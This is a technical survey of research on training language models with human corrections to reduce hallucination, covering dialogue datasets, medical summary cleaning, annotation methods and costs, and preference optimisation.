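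Later methods made models trained on the unedited dialogues more faithful to their sources. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) started with Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had already trained to follow instructions. They used CTRL's tags, and also trained a copy of the model to hallucinate and subtracted that copy's most influential parameter changes from the original. Expert raters found that the source fully supported 96.8% of the resulting replies, up from 72.3% with ordinary training on the same dialogues. However, cooperativeness fell from 1.74 to 1.50 on a three-point scale, and the model copied more of the source.

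Baheti and colleagues scored each original reply for faithfulness, fluency, engagement and diversity. They discarded the 39% that scored worse than they expected the model's own replies to score, and gave the better ones more weight in training. The model's faithfulness score rose from 0.67 to as much as 0.91, compared with 0.99 when it was trained on FaithDial. Its replies were also about a quarter shorter than after normal training on the same data, which may have helped its score.

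Both methods relied on the work of FaithDial's annotators. Daheim and colleagues used the annotators' labels to choose the hallucinated examples, and Baheti and colleagues used the FaithDial critic both to select replies and to measure the result. Together, the studies suggest that much of the gain in faithfulness comes from identifying unsupported replies. Rewriting those replies seems to matter more for keeping them cooperative.

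### Replies that repeat the source whatever the question

The comparison most relevant to chat models starts with a model that was not fine-tuned on hallucinated dialogues for the experiment. Ghaddar and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on FaithDial and gave another copy three examples in its prompt. They also tested Mixtral and ChatGPT, both much stronger models, with three examples each.

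The CHARP test set consists of 1,080 FaithDial dialogues, altered so that the supplied text contains one relevant fact and one distracting fact. In one dialogue, the user's sister is a baker in France and the user asks where else she could work. The text mentions bakeries in France and Germany, and a good reply suggests only Germany. The last question mentions France in the easy version, but in the hard version the model has to get that detail from the start of the conversation. The table gives human ratings for the hard version.

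| Reply | Llama-2-7B, trained on FaithDial | Llama-2-7B, prompted | Mixtral, prompted | ChatGPT, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27% | 13% | 64% | 56% |
| Answers but adds unsupported information | 0% | 37% | 14% | 13% |
| Repeats all of the text, including the irrelevant fact | 35% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Gives only the irrelevant fact | 19% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Claims ignorance though the answer is in the text | 13% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
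| Confuses facts or fails in another way | 6% | 41% | 13% | 21% |

Training on FaithDial doubled Llama's share of correct replies and eliminated unsupported additions, compared with a copy that was only prompted. Avoiding the influence of the original dialogues cannot explain this gain, because the prompted copy had not trained on them either. But the training also introduced new faults. More than half of the fine-tuned model's replies repeated irrelevant text, and 13% claimed ignorance of something the text contained. These false claims of ignorance closely resemble the editing rule, under which workers had to admit ignorance and then offer something from the text.

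Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that FaithDial trains models to ignore the conversation, but the evidence is mixed. The fine-tuned Llama's accuracy fell by nine points when it needed information from an earlier message, while the prompted models' accuracy fell by between seven and 13. The fine-tuned model also often failed when the last question contained everything it needed, answering only 36% of those questions correctly. One reason may be that FaithDial supplies text already chosen to suit the reply, so the model had little practice leaving any of it out.

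The two stronger models, which had no training on corrections, were right about twice as often as the fine-tuned Llama. Both are now several generations old. A current chat model would gain less from learning to use a short text, but it could still pick up the habit of repeating that text or claiming ignorance.

### Chat models that answer from memory

Every FaithDial test gave the model the text it needed, so the results do not show whether corrections reduce errors when a user asks a question without supplying a source.

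Errors of fact are also more common in ordinary use. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 replies from real conversations with chat models and found hallucinations in 251. Of these, 157 contradicted facts about the world, 85 contradicted what the user had written, and nine contradicted earlier parts of the conversation. The errors corrected in FaithDial are closest to the second group, contradictions of what the user had written. Many of the corrections also removed invented hobbies and experiences, which does little to help a model get facts about the world right.

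FaithDial's rule for admitting ignorance is particularly hard to apply to chat models that answer from memory. A FaithDial worker could check whether the supplied sentence contained the answer. When a model answers from memory, there is no sentence to check, and an annotator cannot see which facts the model learned in training. Applied literally, the rule would make the model decline every question that came without a source, including those it could answer correctly.

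*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) offers a better test of the rule when a source is present. The model gets each question twice, once with a text that contains the answer and once with a slightly altered text that does not. It has to answer the first time and abstain the second, so it cannot pass by always refusing. A model that gives the right answer both times fails, because it may be relying on its memory. A user who asked the question without a document would want that answer.

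## A hundred medical summaries with the unsupported claims removed

FaithDial's workers edited more than 21,000 replies. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether 100 corrected examples could be enough for a larger model. They took summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital and corrected the statements that the hospital notes did not support. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B, not the chat version, on either the original or the corrected summaries. This model is ten times the size of the Llama model trained on FaithDial. As in FaithDial, people wrote the original text, and the corrections concern faithfulness to a supplied source.

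### Why the doctors' summaries go beyond the notes

The summaries came from MIMIC-IV-Note, a database of 331,793 anonymised notes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each note has a "brief hospital course" section, which describes the patient's stay for other medical staff. Most also have discharge instructions, which explain the stay to the patient in plain language. The researchers used the hospital course (552 words on average) as the model's input and the discharge instructions (113 words on average) as the target summary.

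A doctor writing discharge instructions knows more than the hospital course contains. In the notes to their dataset, *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain that doctors may include information that nobody wrote down, that appears elsewhere in the patient's records, or that changed just before discharge. Such statements are usually not errors, but a model that receives only the hospital course cannot infer them.

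Suppose the notes say that a patient started taking warfarin, a blood thinner, but don't give the dose, and the doctor's summary lists it as 5 mg. SFT on this example makes the model more likely to write "5 mg" without support from the notes. From many examples like this, the model learns that summaries often include doses and which doses are common. Given a new patient's notes with no dose, it may write a plausible one.

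Hegselmann and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient whose notes suggested increasing metformin, a diabetes drug, but gave no dose. Llama trained on the original summaries generated a summary with instructions to take 1,000 mg twice a day. When trained on the corrected summaries, it gave no dose and included advice to see a doctor about adjusting the diabetes medication. Both generated summaries wrongly included instructions to continue antibiotics at home.

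### How the experts labelled and cleaned the summaries

Two sixth-year German medical students labelled the 100 summaries. Both had passed their second state examination, were working in a hospital and co-authored the study. After practising on 12 examples, they labelled the summaries separately and then agreed on a final set of labels.

Nine of the protocol's eleven labels are for unsupported facts: conditions, procedures, medications, times, locations, numbers, names, words and anything else. The other two are for statements that contradict the notes and statements that contradict medical knowledge, such as telling a patient it is fine to drive after a seizure. The annotators marked the shortest passage that contained each error. They treated the hospital course as the only source of facts about the patient, but accepted general advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed".

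Two annotators found 286 hallucinations in the 100 summaries. Only 54% of these were found independently by both, so the annotators probably missed some others. If their misses were unrelated and every hallucination was equally easy to spot, the overlap implies that about 25 more remained. The true number could well be higher, since two people with the same training tend to miss the same things.

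The researchers then edited the marked passages, replacing each unsupported claim with a useful fact from the notes if there was one and deleting it otherwise. They do not report how many claims they replaced and how many they deleted. They also made a second corrected set, fixing typing errors and gaps left by the anonymisation.

### What changed after training

One version of Llama was fine-tuned on all 100 original summaries, and another on all 100 cleaned ones. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, received either five original or five cleaned summaries as examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Each version summarised the same 20 hospital courses, and the two annotators checked the results. The table gives averages per summary.

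| Model and examples | Hallucinations | Missing key facts | Medical jargon terms | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 165 |

Training on cleaned summaries reduced Llama's hallucinations by 40%. Its summaries were almost as long as before and left out about the same number of key facts, so brevity does not explain the improvement. They also contained more jargon, perhaps because the replacement facts came from notes written for medical staff.

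Most of the reduction came from two labels. Unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 across the 20 summaries, and unsupported medications fell from 9 to 1. Unsupported words barely changed, from 11 to 10, and contradictions of the notes went from 3 to 4. These counts are too small to be more than suggestive, but they fit the explanation above that the cleaned examples made Llama less likely to add plausible details and did little to help it read the notes correctly.

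The effect on overall quality is unknown because the annotators did not rate the versions of Llama and GPT-4 that had received the original or cleaned summaries. They rated a Llama trained on the second corrected set, in which language errors were also fixed, and GPT-4 with either examples from that set or none. They scored relevance, consistency, simplicity, fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. This Llama had a median of 4 for consistency with the notes, compared with 3 for the doctors' own summaries. Both had a median of 4 for simplicity, fluency and coherence.

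Automatic scores would have been a poor substitute for these ratings. An older model trained on 20,942 uncorrected examples beat GPT-4 when scored by word overlap with the doctors' summaries, although the annotators rated GPT-4 higher on all five qualities. A model can raise its overlap score by imitating the doctors, including their habit of adding unsupported details. GPT-4 was also a poor substitute for the annotators, because it found only about a fifth of the hallucinations in the doctors' summaries when asked to mark them.

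### How strong the evidence is

The main weakness is that the test was small. Llama's average fell by 1.05 hallucinations per summary, but the counts varied widely between summaries. If the two sets of 20 summaries are treated as independent samples, the published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 fewer hallucinations per summary to 0.4 more. Comparing the two versions patient by patient might narrow this range, but Hegselmann and colleagues do not report this. By the same calculation, the evidence that jargon increased is slightly stronger than the evidence that hallucinations fell. The difference for GPT-4, 14 hallucinations compared with 8, could easily be chance.

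The researchers also report results from only one training run on each set of 100 examples. Different examples or a different random order might have given a larger or smaller effect.

The researchers shuffled the five summaries for each patient, so the annotators did not know which model had written each one. This helped guard against bias, since the annotators were co-authors and might have expected training on the cleaned examples to work better. However, the same two people labelled the training data and judged the results, which could introduce a bias that shuffling does not remove. If they consistently overlooked some kind of unsupported claim, it would have stayed in the training examples and gone uncounted in the test.

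Finally, the test cases resembled the training examples. All came from the same hospital and from a subset with relatively short notes and long summaries, so the results don't show whether the gain would hold for longer records or another hospital's writing style.

### Why deletions are mild corrections

Deletion is the mildest kind of correction because it gives the model nothing new to learn. It only removes words from the target that the model could not have predicted from the notes. A replacement taken from the notes is nearly as mild, since the model can copy it from the input, much as LaMDA could copy Nadal's age from a search result. None of the edits in this study required Llama to recall a fact from its parameters, so the study doesn't show what happens when annotators replace a chat model's false claims with facts it has not learned.

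Removing unsupported claims can still remove true information that the patient needs. For example, a doctor may have arranged a follow-up appointment that the hospital course does not mention. The protocol treats the appointment as unsupported, so the cleaned summary leaves it out. The count of missing key facts does not include such omissions, because the annotators chose the key facts from the hospital course. A hospital using such a model would need someone to add these details afterwards.

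### A newer model trained on uncorrected summaries

The 2024 study did not test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so it could not show whether the cleaned examples improved the model or only harmed it less than the originals did. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) partly answer this for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller chat model, in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*. They used the same task and benchmark, and clinicians counted the hallucinations without knowing which model had written each summary.

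The model produced 29 hallucinations with prompting alone and 57 after supervised fine-tuning on uncorrected doctor-written summaries. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11, and unsupported medications rose from 1 to 8. Ratings of fluency and coherence also rose.

Seethakantha and colleagues had an automatic detector mark suspect passages in the model's own drafts, had the model revise them, and trained it on the drafts and revisions as preference pairs. They used no human corrections and did not try SFT on cleaned summaries, so the study does not repeat the original comparison. The training reduced hallucinations to 15, and the relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90, which makes it unlikely that the model was just leaving out important content. But contradictions of the notes stayed at 8, more than half of the remaining errors. As in the 2024 study, the model learned to add less unsupported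 information but did not get better at reading the notes.

GPT-4 produced 9 hallucinations with no examples, 14 with original examples and 8 with cleaned ones. These results also suggest that much of the benefit of cleaning comes from avoiding the extra hallucinations that uncorrected examples cause. A chat model that can already summarise may gain little from a small set of cleaned human summaries compared with no examples.

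### Training on clinicians' edits of model drafts

Hospitals increasingly use AI systems to draft medical notes, which clinicians edit before signing. These edits could supply many corrections with little extra work. But like a doctor writing from scratch, a clinician editing a draft has outside knowledge and may add details that weren't in the model's input.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 notes that a commercial product drafted and its users edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input did not support. The estimate is rough because it combines a language model's labels with one researcher's check of 20 notes.

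Those notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues simulated edits for their training experiment. Three small chat models drafted hospital-course summaries from patients' earlier notes in MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written for that patient. A model therefore produced the training targets, although the added medical details came from human text. For some versions, GPT-5.5 also identified the unsupported edits and reversed them before training.

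The table shows results on automatic measures for Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the three models. Coverage is the share of details in the clinician's summary that the model's summary also included, after the researchers removed details the notes did not support.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 7B | Claims supported by the notes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 17.4% |
| All edits | 75.3% | 33.1% |
| 30% of unsupported edits reversed | 78.3% | 34.7% |
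| 50% reversed | 81.1% | 34.0% |
| 75% reversed | 82.8% | 32.6% |
| All reversed | 88.0% | 32.5% |

Training on all the edits nearly doubled coverage but made the summaries much less faithful. Reversing the unsupported edits restored most of the faithfulness and kept nearly all the extra coverage. Even partial filtering helped, which is important because the filter makes mistakes. The filter agreed with clinicians' labels on 78% of 150 edits to another model's drafts. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering instead, only 83.5% of Qwen's claims had support.

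Qwen's summaries also doubled in length, from an average of 109 words before training to 220 after training on the filtered edits. If the number of claims grew in proportion, the average summary contained more than twice as many unsupported claims for a clinician to find, even though their share hardly changed.

Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for 10 patients without knowing which model had written them. For eight patients, they judged the original model's summary more faithful than the one from the model trained on all edits. They judged it more faithful than the summary from the model trained on filtered edits for only one patient.

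An expert's edit is not automatically a good training target. The annotators in the 2024 study avoided this problem by checking each claim against the same text the model would receive. Clinicians editing notes for real patients cannot do this because their job is to make the note complete, so someone has to filter their edits afterwards.

All three training experiments used records from the same Boston hospital, and none tested whether the gains carry over to another hospital or specialty. The commercial notes covered more than 50 specialties at several institutions, but Jeong and colleagues used them only to study how clinicians edit, not to train or test a summarisation model.

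## What corrections cost and which answers to send for correction

The medical study used only 100 corrected summaries, all of one kind. A chat model that answers questions on any subject may need thousands of corrections, and each one takes a person several minutes. Developers therefore have to decide how annotators should make the corrections and which answers to correct.

### Rewriting a draft or fixing its first wrong token

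*onPanda* describes a tool built by StepFun, a Chinese AI company, for correcting a model's answer as it is generated instead of editing the finished text. The annotator reads the model's draft up to the first wrong token, then picks a replacement from the model's 20 most probable alternatives or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. The annotator repeats this until the answer is acceptable.

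Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Kraków and, two sentences later, that she left Kraków for Paris. Someone editing the finished draft has to find and fix both mistakes. With StepFun's tool, the annotator changes the first Kraków to Warsaw and the model rewrites what follows, probably using Warsaw in the later sentence too. But the annotator then has to check the rewritten text for new errors.

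In September 2026, StepFun reported a test in which three of its annotators worked on 21 image-description prompts. Each annotator used three methods on different prompts: editing the finished draft, fixing the first wrong token, and ranking four drafts from best to worst.

| Method | Median time | Mean time | Perplexity | Prompts with an acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the finished draft | 681 seconds | 711 seconds | 1.596 | 21 of 21 |
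| Fixing the first wrong token and continuing | 330 seconds | 516 seconds | 1.181 | 21 of 21 |
| Ranking four drafts | 336 seconds | 684 seconds | 1.161 | 11 of 21 |

Fixing tokens halved the median time but reduced the mean by only 27%, because some prompts still took a very long time. Ranking had a similar median time, but for 10 of the 21 prompts, none of the four drafts was good enough to use.

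Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model, in this case the model that wrote the drafts. It is the exponential of the average training loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model gives every token a probability of 100%, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 50%. The model's fresh drafts had a perplexity of 1.171, or about 85% per token. Fixing tokens raised this by 1%, which is less than the ordinary variation between drafts. Editing the finished draft raised it by 36%, to the equivalent of 63% per token, so by this measure heavily edited text is no longer on-policy. If the edits made up a tenth of the text, the model must have given each edited token a typical probability of about 4% to produce that rise.

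The test was small, and one or two difficult images could have shifted the means considerably. Each method also ran on different software, so the interface may explain part of the difference. Human judges preferred the token-corrected answers to the edited ones in 55% of pairs, which suggests that saving time did not lower quality. StepFun did not train a model on either set of answers, so it is unknown whether the lower perplexity leads to a better chat model. Token correction also needs drafts that are mostly right, since annotators have to intervene more often when errors are frequent.

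The percentage of time saved would probably be smaller for factual answers. An annotator can check an image description by looking at the image, but has to search for evidence to check an answer about Marie Curie, and the search takes as long with either method. If every answer needed ten minutes of searching on top of StepFun's times, the saving in mean time would fall from 27% to 15%.

### The bill for 10,000 corrected answers

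A budget should use the mean time per answer, because the total includes the slow cases. At StepFun's means, correcting 10,000 answers would take about 1,975 hours by editing finished drafts and about 1,430 hours by fixing tokens. At $17.50 an hour, the middle of the range that FaithDial's workers earned, editing would cost about $34,600 ($3.46 per answer) and fixing tokens about $25,100 ($2.51 per answer). Using the median time for fixing tokens would give only 917 hours, which is more than a third too low.

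StepFun's records from everyday use show the same gap between median and mean times. Its annotators completed 25,596 sessions on image tasks, which took 3,557 hours in total. The median session lasted 1.65 minutes, but the mean was 8.3 minutes, close to the mean in the test.

Screening workers and checking their work add to the cost of wages. Dziri and colleagues gave FaithDial applicants a 20-question test, ran a pilot of about 60 tasks and had a linguistics student review around ten tasks per worker every day. Specialists also cost more than crowdworkers. If they charged $100 an hour, the same 10,000 corrections would cost about $197,500 by editing and $143,000 by fixing tokens.

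### Prices in other studies

Correcting an answer can be much quicker than writing one. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) built the QA-Feedback dataset from a small model's answers to ambiguous questions. Workers marked irrelevant, false and missing information, then rewrote the answer with as few changes as possible. This took about six minutes per question, compared with about 15 minutes for people who wrote answers to such questions from scratch. Ranking four of the model's answers also took six minutes.

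More detailed corrections take longer. In *ANAH*, by Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), an annotator typically needed 20 minutes per answer to find a source passage for every sentence, classify any error and write a correction. At that rate, the dataset's roughly 4,400 answers would have taken almost 1,500 hours, so the researchers had GPT-4 write a first version for people to check. For *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called FAVABench by paying students to mark and classify errors in chat models' answers and suggest fixes.

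Some studies replace people entirely with models. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to make 16,000 preference pairs for models that answer questions about images. It puts the cost at $4,800 with people, $1,600 with OpenAI's GPT-4V and $600 with its own pipeline, in which one model finds errors and another rewrites the answer. The table divides these totals by 16,000 to give the cost per pair.

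| Work | Unit | Time per unit | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | One crowdwork task | 6 minutes | $1.70, plus a bonus of up to $0.40 |
| QA-Feedback | One answer, marked and rewritten | 6 minutes | $1.65 |
| FAVABench | One answer, with errors marked, classified and corrected | 10 minutes | $3.50 |
| ANAH, by hand | One answer, with every sentence checked against a source | 20 minutes | Not reported |
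| Image answers, by people | One preference pair | More than 20 seconds | $0.30 |
| Image answers, by GPT-4V | One preference pair | 8 seconds | $0.10 |
| Image answers, by the automatic pipeline | One preference pair | 5 seconds, after 5.7 hours of training | $0.04 |

These figures are not directly comparable because they measure different work. QA-Feedback's workers had the relevant Wikipedia passages and a human-written answer beside the draft, and only 24% of the errors they marked were factual. Most of the others were irrelevant or repeated text, which a reader can spot without research. FAVABench's annotators checked claims against the web. The 20 seconds for a human preference pair is about a thirty-fifth of the time StepFun's annotators took to edit an image description, so it can hardly cover the same checking and rewriting.

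Pay rates also differ between studies. The QA-Feedback figures work out to $16.50 an hour and FAVABench's to about $21 an hour, while $0.30 for 20 seconds would be $54 an hour. Comparisons within one study are safer, such as six minutes versus 15 minutes in QA-Feedback.

### What random sampling wastes

The simplest way to choose answers is to sample users' questions at random. The answers then have the same mix of topics and errors as in real use, and they also show how often the model is wrong. But many of them need no correction. In StepFun's everyday use, 49% of image sessions ended with no change to the draft.

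If random sampling gave the same result, developers would need about 19,600 answers to get 10,000 with corrections. At StepFun's average session length, this would take about 2,730 hours. About half the answers would yield no correction. If the sessions without corrections were also the quickest, each took no longer than about 1.65 minutes, so together they would take at most 270 hours, about a tenth of the total.

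More time is wasted on factual answers, because an annotator has to check every claim in an answer before concluding that it has no errors. At FAVABench's ten minutes per answer, the 9,600 clean answers would take 1,600 hours. The waste also grows as models improve. Mishra and colleagues found at least one error in 60% to 70% of answers from each of three 2023 chat models. If a newer model made errors in only 5% of its answers, annotators would have to check 200,000 answers to find 10,000 to correct, which would take more than 33,000 hours.

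The choice of prompts also affects the error rate. Answers in FAVABench contained fewer errors when the prompts came from No Robots, a dataset whose questions often required less knowledge or concerned popular facts. Developers who use easy prompts will therefore pay annotators to confirm many correct answers.

### Choosing answers that are likely to be wrong

Users sometimes point out errors themselves, which costs the developer nothing. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted users' negative feedback from public collections of conversations. A model classified only 47.9% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal preference, such as a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it to be vegan. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's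 classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

The useful complaints contain information that a model often can't work out for itself. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the criticised answers, it resolved 70% of the problems without seeing the user's comment and 89% with it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. A model judged whether each problem was resolved, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24). Comments also helped when the researchers planted the errors themselves, and the automatic judgments were much more reliable in that test.

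These results support showing the annotator the user's complaint along with the answer. However, users can only report errors they notice. Someone who asks where Marie Curie was born probably doesn't know, and may accept a wrong answer such as Kraków. A sample of flagged answers will therefore contain many obvious mistakes and failures to follow instructions, but too few plausible falsehoods, which are the errors that most need factual correction.

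Another option is to select answers in which the model gave some tokens a low probability. StepFun's tool colours each token by its probability, and one annotator reported checking the low ones first because they were more likely to be wrong. This can save time, but a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased the sentence in several ways. This method would also miss false claims to which the model gave a high probability, and an annotator who relies on the colours may overlook them.

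Developers can also sample more questions about rare topics, since models make more errors about obscure people. But annotators take longer to find evidence on these topics and may find none. The corrections will also include many facts that the model has not learned, and such facts dominate the training loss.

For a fixed budget, covering more topics may be better than asking more questions about each one. Ji and colleagues trained a model to detect errors in answers and tested it on new questions. Its accuracy was 81.8% when the topics had appeared in training and 80.2% when they had not. They concluded that adding topics should take priority over adding questions. The gap is small, though, and they measured it on an error detector, not a chat model trained on corrections. They also chose topics that appear often in books, so the result may not apply to rare ones.

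Dziri and colleagues selected conversations for FaithDial partly by how easy they would be to repair. They chose Wizard of Wikipedia, where 20% of replies contained nothing the source supported, over TopicalChat (47%) and CMU-DoG (61%). Workers would have had to rewrite such replies from scratch. The source texts in Wizard of Wikipedia were also shorter, which makes them quicker to check.

They then removed conversations with no supplied text and kept those that the apprentice had started. They had the budget to correct 44% of the remaining training conversations and all of the test and validation conversations. Selecting conversations this way made the editing cheaper but left out the replies and long sources that cause the most trouble, which may be one reason the trained models hallucinated more on the other two datasets.

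### How sampling only errors skews the training set

Training only on answers that needed correction gives the model a distorted picture of how it should answer. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and makes an error in 2,000 of them, and annotators replace the false claim with an admission of ignorance in half of those 2,000 answers. Admissions then appear in 10% of the full set but in 50% of a training set made only of corrected answers, so a model trained on the corrected answers alone may learn to claim ignorance far more often than it should.

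Deletions can cause a similar problem. In FAVABench, just under half of the errors were wrong names, dates or other entities that an annotator could fix by changing a phrase. Most of the rest were false sentences, invented things, opinions and unverifiable claims, which annotators mainly fix by removing text. If a training set came only from flawed answers, a large share of its targets would be shortened, and the model could learn to leave out things it knows.

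Developers can fix this by including some answers that needed no correction. In the example, they could add 800 of the 8,000 clean answers, chosen at random, and count each one ten times in training. In general, each answer gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. The weighted set again has admissions in 10% of its answers, but annotators have checked only 2,800 answers instead of 10,000. This assumes that developers can tell in advance which answers are likely to contain errors. An imperfect filter would label some flawed answers as clean, so annotators should check the 800 as carefully as the others.

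Answers that need no correction still have some use. StepFun keeps them as training examples alongside the corrected ones. They add little to the loss because the model generated them and already assigns them high probability, but they make training less likely to change answers that were already good. About 15% of the replies in FaithDial's training data also needed no change, because its workers edited whole conversations.

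The best proportion of clean examples to include is an open question. Xiao and colleagues tried several mixtures when training their error detector and got the best results with 1.2 clean sentences for every hallucinated one. The best mixture for a chat model may be different, because it has to learn how to answer rather than how to tell clean sentences from hallucinated ones.

### How often annotators agree

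Careful annotators often correct the same answer differently. StepFun had four annotators independently correct the same draft for each of 21 image prompts. Two annotators chose exactly the same position for the first error in only 31% of comparisons, or 44% when a difference of up to four tokens was allowed. Random choices would have matched exactly 0.2% of the time, so the annotators were responding to the same problems. When two annotators chose the same position, they chose the same replacement token 69% of the time, so they made the same first correction in about a fifth of all comparisons.

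People agree more on which sentences contain errors than on the exact words that are wrong or the type of error. In QA-Feedback, two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error for 92% of sentences. In FAVABench, agreement was 75% on whether a sentence contained an error and 60% on the exact type. Agreement was probably higher in QA-Feedback because its workers all checked against the same supplied passages.

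Some disagreements between annotators don't harm the training data. One annotator may change "born in Kraków" to "born in Warsaw" and another to "born in Poland's capital", and both corrections are true. Either can serve as a target for SFT, which needs only one good answer. It is worse when one annotator misses an error that another catches, because the false claim may then stay in the target. A second annotator would catch some of these errors but roughly double the labour, so developers might double-check only answers with many claims or little evidence.

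### Whether models can replace annotators

StepFun also tested whether current models could make the same corrections as its annotators. The models received a prompt and an answer, mostly in Chinese and about images, and had to accept the answer or correct its first error. GPT-5.5 did best. It accepted 53% of the answers that the annotators had accepted and matched 10% of their corrections, which gave it an overall score of 17% (F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates).

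GPT-6 was better at correcting flawed answers. It found the annotator's first error in 24% of them, and in 16% it also made the same correction. These rates are not far below those at which people matched one another, 31% and about 21%, although the human figures come from a different and much smaller set. The low scores therefore reflect the exact-match requirement as much as the models' ability. GPT-6's more serious fault was that it left only 17% of the good answers alone. A developer who used it without supervision would get many unnecessary changes, which might introduce errors.

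Models do better when a test accepts any correct repair. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on true passages and answers into which other models had inserted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at judging whether a text contained errors, scoring about 84% in Chinese and 85% in English, with half credit for answering that it was uncertain. Most of the other models scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. When Gemini located an error, it corrected it 82% of the time in Chinese and 86% in English. Web search results improved detection and correction, but weaker models with search still lagged behind the strongest models without it.

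Errors inserted on purpose may be easier or harder to find than a chat model's own. Qiu and colleagues also tested models on natural errors and found that their detection scores on the two kinds of text were strongly correlated (0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English). The ranking of models should therefore be similar on both, even if the exact scores differ.

It is cheaper to have a model propose corrections and a person check them. In ANAH, the final human-checked corrections matched GPT-4's proposals 79% of the time. This figure may overstate the quality of the proposals, because the annotators saw them first and could have accepted corrections they would not have written themselves. GPT-4 assigned the same label as people to 76% of the claims that the source neither supported nor contradicted, compared with 90% of the claims without errors.

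Finding the errors seems to be the more important step. When Xiao and colleagues skipped their detector and had a model rewrite whole answers, training on the resulting pairs reduced the share of image descriptions that mentioned nonexistent objects only from 46% to 42%. When the detector identified the errors first, the share fell to 5%.

Using a model to approve human corrections is also risky. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only when it had a simulated user's feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the fixed and unfixed answers, and chose the fixed one in only 55% of cases. An automatic judge could therefore reject corrections of errors that models fail to notice, which are the corrections most worth paying a person to make.

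Developers could fine-tune a model to find and correct errors, but it may not improve on material unlike its training examples. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on Chinese text, English text and records of AI agents at work, in which other models had inserted errors. The fine-tuned models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors in held-out examples made the same way. On datasets from other sources, which tested only detection, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. The researchers suspect that these datasets contained different kinds of error. Before relying on an error-finding model, developers would need to compare its decisions with human corrections of their own chat model's answers, including a random sample of the answers that the error-finding model judged correct.

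## Training on the error as well as the correction

An annotator's correction yields both the original draft and a corrected answer. Plain SFT trains the model only on the corrected answer, so the model gets no signal that the draft was wrong.

Preference training uses both the original text and the corrected one. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes using the edited text as an SFT target or pairing it with the original as preference data. These pairs differ from ordinary ones, in which the model writes both answers and a judge picks the better one.

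### How direct preference optimisation works

Most of the studies below use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains directly on preference pairs. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, give its loss in the standard form. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

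Here *p*_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before DPO began, so each fraction is the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The bracketed term is the difference between the two changes, and the loss falls as it grows. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy.

At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the correction's probability and halves the draft's, the loss falls to about 0.41 with β at 0.5. The weight on further updates from that pair also falls, from 0.5 to 0.33, so training concentrates on pairs the model has not yet learned to separate.

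Suppose an annotator corrects the draft "Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867" by changing Kraków to Warsaw. The words before the city have the same probability in both sentences, so they cancel out. At the city, training makes Warsaw more likely and Kraków less likely, which is the signal that SFT lacks. The words after the city don't cancel, because their probabilities depend on what precedes them. Training therefore makes "in 1867" more likely after Warsaw and less likely after Kraków, although the date is right in both sentences. In a long answer with an early correction, much of the signal can fall on words that the annotator didn't change.

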